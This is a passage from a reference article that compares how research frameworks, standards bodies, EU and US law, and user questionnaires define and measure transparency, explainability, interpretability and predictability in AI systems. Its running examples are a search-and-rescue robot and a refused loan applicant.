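|---|---|---|---|
| Controllability | Change or overrule a decision, goal or belief | The teammate chooses the basement instead | "change the system's decision" |
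| Directability | Guide the system's actions | The teammate accepts the plan but sends the robot in first to check that the kitchen is safe | "guide the system's behavior" |
| Contestability | Dispute the system's elements or the relations between them | The teammate asks about a baby trapped elsewhere | "challenge the system's decision" |
| Predictability | Estimate future or other functional elements | The teammate expects the robot to go wherever it perceives people | "predict the system's next action" |
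| Verifiability | Check informally that the reasoning makes sense | The teammate judges that the reason sounds valid | "check that the system's behavior makes sense" |
| Traceability | Find the cause of a decision, goal or belief | The teammate concludes that the sensor readings caused the decision | "find the cause of the system's decision" |

Controllability and directability require only an interpretable system, although understanding improves them. The other four require an understandable system.

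Disclosure alone may not give people control. A teammate who hears about the kitchen plan can object in time, but cannot change it unless the robot accepts orders. Verhagen's doctoral dissertation, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (2026), treats the authority to override an agent as part of the collaboration's design. People may also need to know how to use that authority. Tielman, Suárez-Figueroa and colleagues (2024) call an explanation "actionable" if it tells people how they can influence the consequences of a system's behaviour.

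Predictability has a broader meaning here than elsewhere in this reference, because it includes estimating the system's present state, such as its current goal. The example in the table is still close to a prediction test, since the teammate has learned a rule that applies to rooms the robot has not yet mentioned.

The reason the robot gives determines which rule the teammate learns. In another of the paper's examples, the robot says it will search the kitchen because nobody has done so yet. Someone who hears this would expect it to go to another unsearched room next, whereas someone who hears about the trapped people would expect it to follow its sensors. These predictions conflict if the bedroom is unsearched but seems empty, while the sensors detect someone in a bathroom the robot has already searched. Both reasons may be true, but a teammate who knows only one could predict the wrong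 room.

### The four claims and their proposed tests

The framework leads to four claims:

1. Explainability gives users more knowledge of the system, or a more complete mental model of it, than transparency does.
2. More knowledge of the system improves collaboration and eventually team performance.
3. Transparency enables controllability and directability, but not contestability, predictability, verifiability or traceability.
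4. Explainability enables contestability, predictability, verifiability and traceability.

Verhagen and colleagues propose testing all four claims in a simulated search and rescue mission. To test Claim 1, some participants could work with a robot that only discloses facts, such as "The kitchen is empty", and others with one that adds reasons, such as "because I just searched it". Experimenters would then measure what each group knows.

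Experimenters can measure how understandable a system is by asking participants how understandable it seems, or by having them choose the better of two possible outputs. Verhagen and colleagues expect objective questions to be more robust. They suggest a technique that Endsley developed to measure situation awareness, which is a person's knowledge of what is happening in a task, what it means and what will come next. Sanneman and Shah had already proposed adapting this technique to explainable AI. Experimenters first decide what users need to know about the system and write questions about it. They then freeze a simulation at random moments, ask the questions and check the answers against the simulation's actual state.

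For Claim 2, the measures include user satisfaction, usability ratings, the number of victims rescued and the time taken. Even if Claim 1 is true, Claim 2 could be false, for instance because participants spend too long reading explanations.

To test Claims 3 and 4, the two claims about prediction, experimenters would again freeze the simulation, but participants would rate statements like those in the table, for example on a seven-point scale from "Totally Disagree" to "Totally Agree". The authors say that full questionnaires would need more research and validation. These ratings would show only how well participants feel they can predict, whereas the proposed test of Claim 1 can show what participants know.

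Testing Claim 3 also requires a comparison with a silent robot, which the claim's stated requirements omit. If participants give a transparent robot an average of 4 out of 7 for predictability, experimenters cannot tell whether transparency raised the score unless they know how participants rate a silent robot. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022) included a silent robot when they tested the framework's distinction between transparency and explainability in *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*.

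### Can explainability be independent of the user?

Verhagen and colleagues define explainability as giving causes and relations to clarify what the system has disclosed, "making it easier for users to understand, analyze, and exploit this information". This definition is hard to reconcile with calling explainability objective, because an explanation that helps one user understand may not help another.

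Suppose the robot says it will search the kitchen because "cell 14 of the occupancy grid is above threshold". A technician knows this means the sensors have probably found someone, but a firefighter does not. If explainability only means giving a cause, the robot has explained its decision to both. If it also means making the decision easier to understand, the robot has explained it only to the technician, so explainability depends on the user after all.

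The wording also makes the framework partly circular. It defines understandability as knowledge of elements that the system has "disclosed and clarified". If clarifying means helping users understand, then explainability produces understanding by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. *XAI Handbook* (Palacio, 2021) finds various circular definitions of "explanation" in the field, a problem the Verhagen framework was partly intended to avoid.

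Verhagen et al. could answer that explainability is meant to make understanding easier but does not always succeed. They already describe it as an activity "aimed at increasing user knowledge" and say that its effectiveness is subjective. They could make the definition match by removing the words about making understanding easier. The robot would then count as explaining itself even when its reasons are useless to the listener. This seems acceptable, because experiments could then find out which explanations help.

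Another complication is that the authors expect explanations to work best when designers adapt them to the user's state of mind and background knowledge. In one of their examples, the robot gives no safety instructions because it assumes that the user is a firefighter, so its message depends on that assumption. Explainability could still be objective in a narrower sense that the authors also use, that the process is reproducible. Given the same program and the same assumption, the robot would produce the same message for any listener.

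### Does transparency already let people predict?

According to Claim 3, transparency does not enable predictability. But Verhagen and colleagues also discuss Sanneman and Shah's scheme, in which a system explains what it did, why it did it and what it might do next, and say that a system that merely discloses its next actions is being transparent. If a robot announces that it will search the bathroom after the kitchen, its teammate can correctly say where it will go next, so transparency seems to have made the robot predictable.

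Other researchers use "transparency" in a way that sharpens the conflict. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) describes Chen and colleagues' model of three levels of agent transparency, which builds on Endsley's theory of situation awareness. *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork* (2021) bases its explanations on the same three levels, the last of which is projection, or "What if?". If transparency includes projection, Claim 3 is false by definition. This is partly a difference in terminology, but the bathroom announcement is a problem even under the framework's own definitions.

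Verhagen and colleagues could reply that repeating an announcement is not predicting. Predictability would then cover only what users work out for themselves, and experimenters would have to ask about actions the robot has not announced. Hase and Bansal took a similar precaution to keep explanations from giving away the answer.

However, users can also predict actions that a system hasn't announced if they know its goal. The framework's example of predictability is a hypothetical robot that discloses its goal of saving all children first and explains that children are more vulnerable than adults. The user then predicts that it will search for children rather than adults. This prediction follows from the goal alone, so the explanation adds nothing to it.

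A better test would use a situation that the goal does not cover. Suppose all the children are safe, and the robot finds a healthy young adult and a frail elderly man. The goal of saving children first does not indicate whom the robot will help, but the reason behind that goal suggests the elderly man. If participants who know the reason predict the robot's choice more accurately than those who know only the goal, the explanation has helped.

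These examples support a weaker version of Claim 3, in which transparency lets people make some predictions and explainability lets them make more, especially in new situations. Experimenters could test this by measuring how much more accurately people predict a robot's behaviour when a robot that already discloses its goals and decisions also gives explanations.

### When a question about knowledge asks for a prediction

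One sample question for testing Claim 1 is "Which room will the agent search next?" If the robot has announced the room, the question tests memory. Otherwise, answering requires a prediction. A correct answer could therefore count as both knowledge of the system (Claim 1) and predictability (Claim 4).

This matters when experimenters add up the answers. For example, a test might have four questions, which ask what the robot is doing, why it is doing it, why it has its current goal and which room it will search next. Participants might average 2 correct answers without explanations and 2.5 with them. Experimenters cannot tell from the total whether the extra half point comes from better predictions or entirely from the two "why" questions, which participants can answer by repeating the reasons the robot gave them.

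The question about the next room makes sense in a test of situation awareness, which includes knowing what will come next. It is a problem only if researchers want to know whether understanding improves prediction. They could solve this by scoring memory, knowledge of reasons and prediction separately, then checking whether participants who know the reasons also predict better.

Another answer is that being able to predict a system is part of understanding it. The question would then belong in a test of understanding, but Claim 4 would lose some of its content, because an explanation that left people unable to predict the system would not have produced full understanding. This answer fits poorly with the framework, which defines understandability as knowledge of the system's elements and their relations, and lists predictability as a separate property that understandability enables.

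The 2022 experiment did not fully separate the two. In one version of its situation-awareness test, one of the eight questions was about the robot's next action, and its questionnaire on perceived understanding included predictability in a single average score.

### Users who only think they understand

Verhagen and colleagues state that they do not consider users who have a false impression of understanding the system. This fits their definition of understandability as knowledge, since a false belief is not knowledge. But even a true explanation can create a false impression.

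In the kitchen example, the teammate concludes that the robot goes wherever it perceives people. Suppose it actually goes to the room with the most people. If it perceives one person in the bedroom next door and three in the basement, the teammate may expect it to enter the bedroom, but it will go to the basement. Before seeing this, the teammate might give a 7 out of 7 for "I feel like I can predict the system's next action". Under the proposed test of Claim 4, that rating would count as evidence that the explanation had made the robot predictable.

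Leaving such users out does not solve the problem, because experimenters cannot identify them without testing their understanding. The framework also handles errors unevenly. A teammate who wrongly infers that the area is full of children has still interpreted the robot's goal, because interpretability covers "subjective meanings". But the framework has no category for someone who draws the wrong conclusion from an explanation or believes a false one. If the robot chose the kitchen because it was nearest but said people were trapped there, its teammate would feel well informed but probably make worse predictions.

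Experimenters could deal with this by asking for both a rating and a prediction at each pause. Participants who gave high ratings but predicted wrongly would have a false impression of understanding, while those who gave low ratings but predicted correctly would be underestimating themselves. The framework could also include a fourth class, for systems that users misunderstand. Verhagen and colleagues name false impressions of understanding as a subject for future work.

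### What the 2026 dissertation changes

Verhagen's dissertation reprints the framework almost word for word as a chapter. It keeps the definitions, the four claims and the decision to set aside false impressions, so it does not resolve the four difficulties. Claim 1 keeps its wording even though the 2022 experiment found no evidence that adding explanations to transparency made people feel they understood the robot better.

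Other chapters use the terms differently. Verhagen writes in the introduction that transparency and explanations can both make an agent's behaviour more predictable, which conflicts with Claim 3 as stated but agrees with the weaker version. The conclusion describes interpretability as the "possibility to access, analyze, and exploit disclosed information". The 2021 definition made it a degree of user knowledge, but a possibility can exist before any user has learned anything. The new description also overlaps with the 2021 definition of transparency, which already included enabling users to access, analyze and exploit information, so transparency now leads to interpretability almost by definition.

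"Traceability" also has two meanings. In the framework, it is the user's ability to find the cause of a decision. A later chapter covers meaningful human control, which requires people to remain in control of AI systems and morally responsible for what those systems do. There, traceability means that someone who designs or works with the system has a proper technical and moral understanding of it, so that others can trace its behaviour back to that person.

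The same chapter reports a focus group with five experts, one of whom suggested an objective test of an operator's understanding. Experimenters would ask the operator what the robot might do in a particular situation, then run the robot and check the answer. This would directly measure the predictability in Claims 3 and 4 and also expose operators who only think they understand. The expert warned that such a test is very hard to generalize beyond specific situations.

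## Standards and laws: official definitions

Official definitions can affect what a bank has to tell people it refuses credit, as well as how researchers write, which is mostly what academic definitions affect. Technical bodies define the four terms fairly carefully, usually in voluntary documents, while laws, which courts enforce, use them more loosely.

### NIST: what, how and why

NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of that framework, treats transparency, explainability and interpretability as distinct characteristics that support each other. Transparency can show what happened in a system, explainability how the system reached a decision, and interpretability why it did so and what the decision means to the user. NIST is revising the framework, so the definitions may change.

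For the refused loan applicant, the "what" is that the model processed certain figures and refused the application. The "how" is that it compared the applicant's debt-to-income ratio with the limit of 0.35. The "why" is that the applicant already owes too much for this lender.

In the Verhagen framework, by contrast, explainability covers both "how" and "why". A bank that promised "interpretable" decisions would therefore have to give customers reasons under NIST's definition, but only facts they could make sense of under Verhagen's.

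NIST states that transparency increases confidence in a system by promoting understanding, but it cites no experiment to support this. It does not define understandability in this chapter or list predictability among the characteristics of trustworthy AI.

### Mechanism and gist

The NIST chapter refers readers to *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021) for a psychological account of the distinction. In that account, an explanation describes the mechanism that produced an output, while an interpretation gives the output's meaning to someone making a decision. For example, when a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation may be that the car's computer detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

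This account draws on fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store information in several forms at once, from exact details to a simple "gist", and prefer to decide using the least precise form that still makes a meaningful distinction. Suppose half of a set of accounts are malicious, and one program for detecting them is right 52.4% of the time and another 26.7%. A novice might prefer the first. An expert would see that it is barely better than tossing a coin, and that reversing the second program's answers would make it right 73.3% of the time. The expert has the better gist because of background knowledge, so Broniatowski recommends adapting a system's output to different users.

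The distinction is less clear for reasons given in ordinary language. In one of Broniatowski's examples, an algorithm recommends rejecting a rental applicant. An explanation would list the model's coefficients, while an interpretation would point to the applicant's lack of rental history. But Broniatowski also gives "Your application was rejected because you don't have a rental history" as part of a causal explanation that a human might offer, so a refusal letter with this sentence could count as an explanation or an interpretation.

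An interpretation in this sense need not help people predict the system's behaviour. A driver who knows to visit a mechanic still doesn't know what will turn the light on next time. Knowing the mechanism would help more, but only if the driver had the expertise to follow it. The rental applicant, however, can use the gist to make a rough prediction that the algorithm will also reject other people with no rental history.

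*Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems* (Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues, 2025) reports that people still often conflate the two concepts, and sets out to measure them separately.

### A separate entry for predictability

ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 international standard for AI terminology, defines explainability and predictability separately. A system is explainable if it can express the important factors behind its results in a way humans can understand. It is predictable if stakeholders can make reliable assumptions about its output.

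A system can meet either definition without the other. If a black-box system has refused every applicant under 21 for years, people who have noticed can predict that it will refuse the next one, even if nobody knows why. A bank might truthfully tell applicants that it refused them because too much of their income goes to debt, without stating the limit. They would know the important factor but could not predict the decision in a borderline case. The standard therefore leaves open whether explanations make systems predictable.

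Its definition of explainability has the same difficulty as the Verhagen framework's, because it depends on whether humans can understand what the system expresses.

### Transparency in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, describes transparency in recital 27, part of the non-binding introduction that states the law's aims. Transparency there covers traceability and explainability, making people aware that they are dealing with an AI system, informing the organizations that use a system about its capabilities and limitations, and informing affected people about their rights. The recital thus treats explainability as part of transparency, whereas NIST treats the two as distinct.

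The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, uses "explanation" broadly. In *What goes into an explanation?*, it includes information about who develops and manages a system, which NIST would class as transparency.

Article 13 is the AI Act's main transparency rule for high-risk systems, which include systems for assessing people's credit. It requires their operation to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Deployers are the organizations that use a system, such as banks. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must meet this requirement, which includes supplying instructions that the deployer can understand. Article 13 does not directly entitle loan applicants to any information. If a bank builds a model for its own use, it is both provider and deployer, and the information may stay within the bank.

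Recital 72 says that deployers should be able to understand how the system works and what its strengths and limitations are. Article 13, which is binding, requires only that they can interpret its output and use it appropriately. A loan officer could meet that standard by knowing that a score of 80 means a low risk of default, without being able to predict the next applicant's score.

The article also sets no threshold for "sufficiently". The EU's standards bodies are supposed to fill in such details. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a provider that follows the published standards will be presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act.

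### Which provisions apply now

Lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems partly because those standards were delayed. Article 13 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review notes that the 2027 date applies to credit assessment.

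Some of the EU AI Act's transparency duties already apply. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design systems so that people know when they are interacting with AI, according to the European Commission. A bank's customer therefore learns that the chat assistant is a machine, but not how the bank decides on loans.

The start date of Article 86 is less clear. The article gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when a deployer uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects them. The explanations must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The Omnibus did not change that date, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that obligations the Omnibus does not specifically address keep their dates. On that reading, Article 86 would have applied since 2 August 2026.

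However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Under Article 111, which the EU also amended, if a high-risk system is already in use when those rules start, the Act will generally apply to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts operators of the loan models that banks use today until those models are significantly redesigned. For now, an applicant who wants an explanation has a better chance under the EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

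### A refusal over €10 a month

The leading case on explanations under the GDPR began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her creditworthiness insufficient. When she asked how it had assessed her, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, but the score it sent her indicated that her credit standing was very good.

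The Austrian court saw clear signs that this information was wrong. Like the bank's false message about debt, it would have led to bad predictions, because anyone who relied on it would have expected the operator to accept her.

The GDPR entitles people who are subject to certain fully automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, partly because the regulation mentions an "explanation" of such decisions only in a recital. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people do have this right. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data.

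An expert appointed by the Austrian court had proposed that the company disclose:

- the customer's data that went into the score
- the mathematical formula
- the value it gave her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

To let her check all this, the company would also have to list scores it calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

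A patient customer who had the formula could recompute her score, which would make the system simulatable in Lipton's sense, though perhaps not understandable. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that neither "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. A system's complexity also does not excuse a company from explaining it.

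The judges suggested that the Austrian court could accept simpler information, namely how far different personal data would have changed the result. This counterfactual explanation helps a person predict at least one other output, although the judges wanted people to understand a decision well enough to contest it.

They also limited companies' ability to refuse access by citing trade secrets. A company that claims such protection must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Austria cannot keep a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is involved.

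The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. US credit law has a similar requirement in Regulation B, which Broniatowski quotes. Lenders must give the principal reasons for a refusal and "accurately describe the factors actually considered". A bank that refuses people because of their postcode but tells them it was because of their debts would violate both laws. These laws are hard to enforce when a large neural network is used, because a regulator could not easily measure how faithful an explanation is.

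### Transparency as a means or an end

Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, argue that lawyers treat transparency as a means to other ends, such as holding someone accountable for a wrong decision, while XAI researchers treat it as a property of an algorithm and an end in itself. The paper concerns a draft of the AI Act, but its description of the law also fits the 2025 ruling, in which the judges decided what an explanation must contain by considering what people need to contest a decision.

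The description of XAI is too sweeping. DARPA's programme, for example, was meant to produce explanations that help users anticipate a system's behaviour. But the paper's own definition of explainability does illustrate the gap. Gyevnar and colleagues call a system explainable if it automatically produces output with the "syntactic form of an explanation". They add that the output should communicate the system's reasoning, but a sentence can have the right form without doing so. An example is "We refused your application because your score was too low", a kind of statement that Regulation B specifically rules out as insufficient.

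They also report a warning from the legal scholars Edwards and Veale that a right to explanation may be an illusion. Companies could keep making poor automated decisions as long as they gave the people affected some explanation, even one that was no use for challenging the outcome. The 2025 ruling reduces this risk by tying the explanation to the right to contest the decision, but it doesn't require the decision to be good.

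### What the loan applicant can ask for

Suppose a software company in the EU developed the loan model and sold it to the bank. The table shows who would owe information to whom, with the US rule for comparison.

| Provision | Who informs whom | What they must provide | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The bank informs the applicant | How it used the applicant's data to reach an automated decision | Applies |
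| AI Act, Article 13 | The software company informs the bank | A system whose output the bank can interpret, with instructions | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The bank informs the applicant | The model's role and the main elements of the decision | Nominally applies, but probably not usable yet |
| US Regulation B | The lender informs the applicant | The principal reasons for the refusal | Applies |

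Under the GDPR, the bank could probably satisfy the judges by sending the applicant its one-line rule, a definition of debt-to-income ratio and the figures it used, because the rule is short enough to serve as an explanation. If the bank used the linear model with 500 features, a list of the weights would not be enough, but a counterfactual might be.

If a loan officer makes the decision after considering the model's score, the applicant may lose the GDPR right, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 could then help, because it also covers decisions people make based on a system's output. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and its practical effect may be limited, according to an article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme. The European consumer organisation BEUC wants more from Article 86, insisting in *Consumers' right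 to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the information must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively.

Even an explanation that satisfies the law may be a poor basis for prediction. Suppose the bank truthfully says only that it would have approved the loan if the applicant's monthly debt payments had been $1,050 or less, which is the kind of information the judges suggested. If the applicant's income later rises from $3,000 to $4,000 a month, the limit rises to $1,400. An applicant who remembers $1,050 as a fixed limit will wrongly expect another refusal with payments of $1,200.

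These provisions specify what the bank must provide, but none requires it to test whether applicants understand it. Applicants may draw the wrong conclusion from a letter that a judge finds clear. NIST comes closer to requiring evidence, since it encourages developers to test different transparency tools in cooperation with the organizations that use their systems. Broniatowski cites an experiment that supports such testing. In it, a model with few features did not make people's predictions more accurate, and may have made them worse at correcting its mistakes by overloading them with information.

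## Surveys and questionnaires: how researchers and users treat the terms

Asking applicants is the cheapest way for a bank to check whether they understand its letters. Researchers have built questionnaires for this purpose, and usually label the score with one of the four terms or with "predictability". What a score means depends on whether the people who write and answer the questions treat these labels as different properties.

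### Surveys of the literature

Clinciu and Hastie (2019), in *A Survey of Explainable AI Terminology*, examined the terms transparency, intelligibility, interpretability and explainability. They selected papers by relevance and keyword, then manually chose those that define or compare the terms. They presented these definitions alongside entries from three English dictionaries.

Dictionaries do little to distinguish the terms, because they define them through one another. The Oxford English Dictionary includes "to explain" among the meanings of "interpret", and "to make plain or intelligible" among those of "explain". Research papers do much the same. All five entries in the survey's list of published views on explainability mention interpretability or interpretable models, and two don't mention explanation at all.

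Clinciu and Hastie propose treating intelligibility, explainability and interpretability as facets of transparency, with explainability and interpretability overlapping. They quote Weld and Bansal, who call a model intelligible to the degree that a person can predict the effect of changing a feature. Their survey shows that published definitions overlap, but they did not count how often. They recommend an empirical analysis of the literature as future work.

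Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2022) have the same difficulty with the terms in a larger review, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective*, which narrowed 1,707 articles to 58 that study end users. They try to separate terms that other authors use interchangeably. They define explainability as explaining a model's decisions in a form humans can understand, interpretability as explaining how or why a model made a prediction, and a transparent model as one that can explain its steps simply. All three definitions rely on explaining. Yet Haque and colleagues list transparency and understandability as separate effects of explanations on users, alongside trust, usability and fairness, and do not list predictability.

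Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach (2026), in *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales*, chose "transparency" as an umbrella term, partly because they expected users to find it easier than "interpretability". Participants rated their understanding of the concept of technology transparency at 6.1 out of 7 on average. The word seems familiar to them, but they may not all have understood it in the same way.

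### What users mean by understanding

In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) asked 20 crowdworkers, without mentioning prediction, what "understanding an AI system" meant to them. Most brought up predictability. Others mentioned transparency, technical details and what the system is for.

Twenty people are too few to establish how the public uses a word, but many of them seem to treat predictability as part of understanding, which the Verhagen framework does not. If this usage is common, a questionnaire that asks people how well they understand a system will partly measure how well they think they can predict it.

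### A scale for three of the properties

The Subjective Information Processing Awareness scale, or SIPA, asks about transparency, understandability and predictability separately. Tim Schrills, Thomas Franke and colleagues at the University of Lübeck developed it from Endsley's theory of situation awareness, matching the three properties to perceiving, understanding and predicting. Schrills (2025), in *Integrating Humans and Artificial Intelligence in Diagnostic Tasks*, describes how they cut an initial 12 items to six, two for each property. Users answer on a scale from 1 to 6. Typical items are:

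- Transparency: "It was transparent to me which information was collected by the system."
- Understandability: "It was understandable to me how the collected information led to the result."
- Predictability: "The system's information processing was predictable for me."

Transparency here covers only the information the system works with, and excludes its developers' goals and how they trained it. The scale has no items on interpretability.

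Schrills, Sieger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of a Scale to Assess Subjective Information Processing Awareness of Humans*, gave the scale to 317 users of Germany's COVID-19 contact-tracing app and 230 users of a Spotify feature that builds a radio station from one song. Averaging the two items for each property gives these scores:

| | Transparency | Understandability | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
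| Contact-tracing app | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Spotify feature | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

If people must perceive what a system does before they can understand it, and understand it before they can predict it, scores should fall from left to right. They do for the contact-tracing app, but the Spotify users rated their understanding of how the feature processed information higher than their ability to see what information it had. This might be a false sense of understanding, but the differences are small, and some statements may be easier to agree with than others.

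The wording of questionnaire items affects the scores. The Spotify users also filled in a plain-language version of SIPA, with items such as "I understand what the system does with the information". Scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.52, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Scores on the plain version were also more closely related to how much people like engaging with technology. Schrills and colleagues suggest that starting items with "I" led people to rate themselves as well as the system.

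Other researchers have given SIPA scores a different label. In *Mirror Eyes* (2025), 33 people rated a robot head with two kinds of eye display. The average SIPA score was 4.9 for one display and 3.4 for the other. The researchers interpreted this as a difference in "explainability", a word that does not appear in the scale's items.

### Whether the answers separate

Researchers can use factor analysis to test whether people treat several properties as distinct. The method looks for groups of questionnaire items whose answers tend to rise and fall together. If the items on predictability form one such group, or factor, and the items on transparency form another, the two sets probably measure different things.

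The 2024 evaluation of SIPA did not include a factor analysis. Schrills and colleagues kept the three properties separate based on their earlier research. Answers to all six items were highly consistent with one another, which supports using an overall score but gives little sign that users distinguish the properties.

The largest test concerns robots. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2024) defined transparency as a combination of explainability, predictability, legibility (roughly, how clear it is what the robot is doing) and "meta-understanding", which concerns the user's mental model of how the robot works. The researchers wrote 16 items for each. When 322 people rated a robot in illustrated scenarios, their answers formed three factors instead of four. The researchers named these illegibility, explainability and predictability, and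 kept 26 items for the finished scale, TOROS. A second study, in which 901 people watched videos of a robot, supported the three factors in English and Italian, and less clearly in German.

These participants distinguished between a robot that explains itself well and one whose next move is easy to foresee. But when the illustrated scenarios varied the robot's explainability, legibility and predictability independently, each change affected all three factors in the ratings. Making the robot more explainable affected the predictability ratings more than making it more predictable did. The change in explainability accounted for 12% of the variation in those ratings that the other variables left unexplained, and the change in predictability accounted for 7%.

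The study shows that a robot can seem more predictable because it explains itself better. The comparison depends on how strongly the researchers varied each property, so it does not establish that explanations generally matter more. Nobody in the study had to predict anything, so it is unclear whether the explanations helped people foresee what the robot would do.

Schuff and colleagues found even less separation. They divided the feeling of being able to predict a system into three aspects: having seen enough of its behaviour, finding that behaviour consistent, and being able to tell what it will do. Their Perceived System Predictability (PSP) scale has two items for each aspect. They tested it on 200 people, who saw a fictional program sort coloured shapes into classes A and B. The three aspects correlated with each other at 0.88 to 0.90. One-factor and three-factor models both fitted the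 answers well, so the researchers recommend averaging all six items.

In a second study with another 200 people, PSP and SIPA scores had a correlation of 0.86, even though PSP was designed to measure only predictability and two thirds of SIPA's items concern transparency and understandability. People's trust in the system was more closely related to SIPA's predictability items than to its other items, so users do distinguish between the properties to some extent. But their ratings of the properties are so closely related that a high rating for one is weak evidence about that property in particular.

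### What each questionnaire mixes

Another reason for the high correlations is that the scales overlap in content. PSP includes the item "I can tell the reasons for the system's decisions", which would fall under understandability in the Verhagen framework. An explanation that gives people reasons can therefore raise their PSP score directly, even if they feel no better able to predict the system.

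Hein and colleagues review many of the existing scales. One of the best known is the Explanation Satisfaction Scale by Hoffman and colleagues, which has users rate an explanation on a five-point scale. Hein and colleagues object that users must rate whether an explanation is complete when they may not want a complete one, and that researchers cannot use the scale for systems that give no explanations. Their own TechTra scales apply to any technology and measure how much transparency users want as well as how much they perceive. They tested the initial items by having 191 people rate their washing machine, YouTube and an AI chatbot.

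| Questionnaire | What the score is called | What the items ask about |
|---|---|---|
| SIPA | Information processing awareness | Transparency, understandability and predictability |
| PSP | Perceived predictability | Mainly predictability, with one item on reasons |
| TOROS | Transparency | Understandability, explainability and predictability |
| TechTra | Transparency | How and why the product works, what it will do next, its usefulness and trustworthiness |
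| Explanation Satisfaction Scale | Satisfaction | Features of an explanation, such as completeness, accuracy and usefulness |

If a bank used TOROS or TechTra and announced that its new letters had made its loan model "more transparent", the overall score would therefore not show whether applicants found the letters clearer or felt better able to predict the next decision.

The Human-Robot Interaction Video Sequencing Task, or HRIVST, relies less on self-report. People watch clips of a robot at work and put them in order for up to 6 points. A short questionnaire about the robot's intention and their expectations adds up to 2 more. Nair, Rossi and Rossi used the task in *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in HRI* to compare explanations of a robot handling laundry. People averaged 7.2 with short explanations, 5.8 with detailed ones and 6.6 with none. With only 58 people across five conditions,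 none of the differences was statistically significant.

Nair and colleagues describe the task as measuring both legibility and predictability. But people can replay the clips as often as they like, so the ordering task mainly tests whether they can reconstruct what the robot did. Someone could order the clips perfectly and still not know what the robot would do with a different pile of clothes.

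### Feeling able to predict and predicting correctly

The second study by Schuff and colleagues compared ratings with a prediction test. Participants saw how a simple program classified 20 restaurant reviews as positive or negative, predicted its output for new sentences, and then filled in the questionnaires. The program made systematic mistakes. For example, it classified "I do not like it!" as negative but "Wasn't good..." as positive. Some participants also saw an explanation of how much each word mattered, either as a heatmap over the text or as a bar chart. These explanations were faithful because the program classified text by adding up a score for each word.

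People felt better able to predict the program with heatmaps than with bar charts, although both showed the same information. The form of explanation had no significant effect on how accurately they predicted it. The study does not show whether heatmaps raised people's confidence or bar charts lowered it.

The researchers also gave two groups of 25 people, who saw no explanations, a version of the program with random noise in its word scores. These groups predicted much less accurately but did not rate the program as significantly less predictable. The 20 examples included repeated sentences so that people could notice when the program gave different answers for the same sentence.

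PSP scores barely correlated with correct predictions across all 200 participants (0.05). Schuff and colleagues nevertheless conclude that PSP predicts accuracy. In a statistical model that also included trust, time spent and other variables, people with higher PSP scores predicted somewhat better, while those who trusted the program more predicted worse. But when the researchers used accuracy to predict PSP scores instead, the relationship was not significant. The ratings are therefore at best a weak guide to who can predict the program. Hase and Bansal had also found that people's ratings of explanations did not indicate how well they would predict.

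Schuff and colleagues suggest that the unnoticed noise may be a case of the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do. Rozenblit and Keil described this illusion in 2002, and Chromik and colleagues applied it to explainable AI in 2021. Schrills and colleagues cite the 2021 paper when they warn that even an explanation with no diagnostic content can lead users to overestimate their understanding.

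In the restaurant study, people could easily judge for themselves whether a review was positive, and may have mistaken this ability for knowledge of the program. They could not do this with the coloured shapes, and the ratings in that study did differ between more and less predictable versions of the program. This explanation is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it by asking for ratings before and after telling people how many of their predictions were right. If the explanation is correct, ratings should fall most among people who were confident and wrong.

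People can also underestimate how much they have learned. Schuff and colleagues cite a study by Deslauriers and colleagues in which students learned more from active classes than from lectures but felt they had learned less. The students apparently mistook the extra effort for a sign of poor learning. An explanation that makes people think hard could similarly improve their predictions while lowering their ratings.

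Ratings are still the right measure for some purposes. Schrills points out that people decide how to use a system based on how well they think they understand it, even if they are wrong. An applicant who feels certain that the bank will refuse again may never reapply, even after paying off enough debt to qualify. If the bank wants to know why applicants give up, it should ask them how predictable its decisions seem.

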